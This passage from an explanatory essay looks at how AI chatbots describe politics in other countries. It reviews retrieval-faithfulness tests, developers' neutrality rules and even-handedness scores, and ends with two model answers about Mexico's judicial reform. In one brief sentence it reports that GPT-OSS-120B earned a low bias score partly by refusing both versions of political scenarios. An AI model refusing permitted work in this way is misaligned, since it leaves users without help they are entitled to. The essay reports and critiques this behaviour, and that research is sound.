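| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of baseline |
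| Counterfactual | A passage giving the party the position of a distant opponent | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Absent | No relevant passage | 86% |
| Vague | A passage that leaves the position unclear | 85% |
| Contradictory | The passage plus another that conflicts with it | 80% |

The counterfactual test counts an answer as faithful if it follows the passage, so the high score came from attributing to parties positions they don't hold. That is a reasonable way to test whether models use their documents. But when a chatbot finds a fake local news site, an outside reader needs the model to recognize that the site is fake.

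When the relevant passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position. Claude and Qwen almost always said the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

When the passage was vague, only 61% of answers mentioned the limits of the evidence, and about a quarter added claims that the passage didn't support. A reader would have no sign that the source was unclear.

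When passages contradicted each other in the German test, GPT and Qwen often answered from the first one, while Claude mentioned both without fully describing either. The first passage usually gave the party's real position, so GPT and Qwen may have favored it because it matched their training rather than because it came first in the search results. The preference for the first passage also didn't appear in the Dutch test.

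The models handled two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, somewhat differently, typically merging conflicting passages about them into a single position without pointing out the conflict. Peters and colleagues suggest that models may need some prior information about a party to detect conflicts in the evidence about it. If so, the problem could be worse for parties in countries with little coverage, about which models have even less information.

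The models also softened the parties' language, with sizeable differences between parties, particularly for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. Hiding the parties' names reduced this for GPT, and answering in English narrowed the differences between parties, but neither is a general remedy. When passages were vague, hiding the names slightly improved answers about most parties but made GPT's and Qwen's answers about BSW clearly worse.

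The softening is the least certain result, because the judges disagreed about it more than about other aspects of impartiality. The rewritten passages were also more intense than the parties' originals, so a model that toned them down may sometimes have come closer to what the party wrote. No humans checked the judges' decisions. The test covers two rich countries with a free press, and nobody knows whether the scores would hold for Mexico.

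### Developers' rules on political questions

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The current version, from 29 October 2026, rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two matter most to outside readers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should be truthful about what they are uncertain of and should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

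*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, lists taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion among OpenAI's 2025 rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in substance, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. Deciding which views count as a side in Mexican politics is a hard case.

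Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should stay accurate and comprehensive, and should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude should also try to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and be able to describe each side in terms its supporters would accept. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these rules.

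Some of Anthropic's training goals reflect American politics. One is for Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal. That goal gives little guidance on a dispute about elected judges in Mexico.

Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct focuses on keeping humans in control of superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It is meant for models developed in 2027 and beyond, so it can't be the reason Copilot answers political questions as it does now.

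Readers can at least compare Google's Gemini with the others on test results. Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on the same topic but from opposing political positions. It used a language model to compare the depth and helpfulness of the two answers in each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The conditions differed somewhat, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions and Gemini and GPT-5 ran without any.

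Anthropic writes that its test focused mainly on current American debates and did not assess international contexts, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle politics elsewhere. OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models when it ran its own test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The company has since released a broader set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as measuring how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A model could pass such a test and still describe Mexican politics badly if the Spec gives it little guidance on how to do so.

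An even-handed model can also be wrong about both sides or refuse to help either. In *Poli-Bias*, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest bias score partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a judge, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but failed to address the request.

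Abboud and colleagues did test countries outside the United States, though on wars and other conflicts between states. On their 15-point scale of unequal treatment, all seven models scored higher for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional or uncontested ones. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. For six of the seven models, the difference was largest in wording, such as calling one country's action an "invasion" and another's a "security operation".

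European law may lead to more tests outside the United States. In August 2026 ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Kerche and colleagues explain that OpenAI must therefore assess the risks in how it selects sources, and that approved researchers can request its data.

### Balance or accuracy where the state controls the press

Suppose every newspaper in a country reports that the president won a fair election, because the government would close any that didn't. Foreign observers report fraud. If an answer gives each side one paragraph, the reader may conclude that the evidence is equally strong on both sides.

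This answer has some merit because a reader who sees only the observers' verdict won't learn what the country's citizens hear or why many of them may support the president. A model that always gave foreign accounts more weight would also repeat their errors.

Fifty newspapers that print the same government script count as one source. The answer should explain the government's position as fully as that of election observers, and then say what each side could have known. If the government published only a national total and the observers compared results from 400 polling stations, the reader can see why the observers' account deserves more weight. If the government kept all observers out, this is harder, and the answer should say that nobody independent could check the count.

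A neutral tone can also make an answer inaccurate. If a party demands the expulsion of a whole minority and a chatbot writes that it "favours stricter migration rules", the sentence sounds impartial but misstates the party's position. A resident would know what the party wants, but an outside reader depends on the chatbot's wording. A short quotation with the speaker's name is more accurate, though it repeats ugly language.

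### Answering or declining to answer

A chatbot that finds no good source can decline to answer or rely on memory. The better choice depends on how often its memory is right and how much harm a mistake would do. If *p* is the chance of being right, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one, answering is better when:

pb > (1 − p)h, or h/b < p/(1 − p)

Claude scored 93% in *Polistemics*, which makes the right-hand side 0.93/0.07, or about 13, so answering is worthwhile unless a mistake does more than 13 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, which scored 79%, the limit is about 4. Both models are accurate enough for a curious reader, but perhaps neither is accurate enough for an asylum official.

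Those rates are for major German parties in an election close to the models' training cutoff. For a small party in a country with little coverage, *p* might be 50%, and the limit would fall to 1. The model may also lack an accurate estimate of *p*, and the reader certainly has none.

Often the best compromise is for the model to answer from memory and tell the reader it is doing so. Peters and colleagues count this as overstepping because the answer goes beyond the evidence supplied. That seems too strict when the reader has no better source and the answer is clearly labeled. Labeling has a drawback, though, because highlighting uncertain text made readers trust whole answers less. A warning about a specific claim that gives a reason, such as "I found no source later than 2024 for this", is more useful than a general reminder that chatbots make mistakes.

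### Adapting to the reader

A Norwegian may need an explanation of the Mexican Supreme Court's powers that a Mexican lawyer would find tiresome. Adapting to the reader saves time and can prevent misunderstandings, but the model risks adapting its conclusions too.

In its own products, OpenAI (2025) allowed personalisation and localisation to change the default behaviours it called guidelines, but not its firmer rules, except where local law required it. Under that legal exception, the same question about a leader could get different answers in two countries. OpenAI committed to being open about significant changes of this kind. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 version adds guidance on how a model should use context, including memories of earlier conversations.

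There is some evidence of the danger. Kerche and colleagues cite research in which models' summaries tended to match users' existing beliefs. Abboud and colleagues found that mentioning the user's nationality often changed a model's answer about a conflict, but the overall tilt towards the user's country was small and statistically significant for only one of the seven models. Both large Qwen models still shifted towards the aggressor when the user came from the aggressor country.

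Giving everyone the same answer also causes problems. An answer written for residents leaves out background that outsiders need, and one written for outsiders may be too basic for residents. A reasonable rule is to adapt the explanations to the reader and keep the claims the same. The Norwegian and the Mexican lawyer should get the same election date, the same account of the dispute and the same assessment of the evidence. Researchers could check whether a model follows this rule by asking it the same question as several different people and comparing the claims in its answers.

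### The Mexican question answered twice

The Norwegian reader asked why Mexico reformed its judiciary and whether the reform endangers democracy. Here is an invented example of a weak answer:

> Mexico reformed its judiciary to fight corruption and make judges accountable to the people. Under President Claudia Sheinbaum's reform, citizens elect judges, including the eleven justices of the Supreme Court. Supporters say this makes Mexico more democratic, while critics worry about judicial independence. The next judicial elections are in 2027. It is not yet clear whether the reform endangers democracy.

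It is polite and balanced, and an outside reader would probably find nothing wrong with it. An improved answer could use Mexico's official gazette, its press, election observers and V-Dem's researchers:

> In September 2024 Mexico amended its constitution so that voters elect all federal judges. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed the reform, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, defends it. The first vote, on 1 June 2025, had a turnout of about 13%. The Supreme Court now has nine justices instead of eleven. The next vote is due in June 2028. Many pages still say 2027, but an amendment published on 2 June 2026 changed the date. The reasons for the reform are disputed. The government says it wanted to root out corruption in the courts, while Mexico News Daily, an English-language outlet, says López Obrador was angry at rulings against his main projects. Both could be true. The law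 bars parties from campaigning for judicial candidates, but observers from the Organization of American States (OAS) warned that voters had received cheat sheets for the ballot and that a committee set up by the executive had proposed the winners. Whether the reform endangers democracy depends partly on what you mean by democracy. Sheinbaum cites the elections as proof that Mexico is very democratic, because the people choose their judges. V-Dem, a research project that uses experts' ratings, also considers whether institutions can check the government. It calls Mexico an "electoral autocracy" and names the reform as the main cause of the decline. The reform's opponents in Mexico include opposition legislators and jurists. If you are asking because of a contract or a court case, you will need a Mexican lawyer's view of how the new courts handle cases like yours.

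Each change has a reason:

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Credits López Obrador with the proposal | The weak answer named the wrong president |
| Gives nine justices and mentions the old number | Readers will still find "eleven" on older pages |
| Gives the new election date and says when it changed | A reader who finds "2027" elsewhere will know which date is newer |
| Attributes each motive to a source | The weak answer presented the government's explanation as fact |
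| Describes the cheat sheets as well as the law | The ban on party campaigning alone gives the wrong idea of who influenced the vote |
| Explains the two ideas of democracy | "Only time will tell" hides a disagreement that waiting won't settle |
| Mentions contracts and court cases | The reader may have more at stake than the question suggests |

The improved answer is about four times as long. Because a casual reader might stop after the second paragraph, it puts the undisputed facts first, although this delays the answer to the reader's question. A shorter version could omit the number of justices and still mention the cheat sheets.

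The answer also does not meet some of the proposals. The detailed criticism of the reform comes from international bodies, and the answer names no Mexican legislator or jurist who opposed it, so the next step should be to search the Spanish-language press. The answer doesn't say who owns Mexico News Daily. Its account of the cheat sheets comes from a press digest by the Supreme Court, which had a stake in the dispute. Before publishing that paragraph, a journalist should read the OAS observers' own report.
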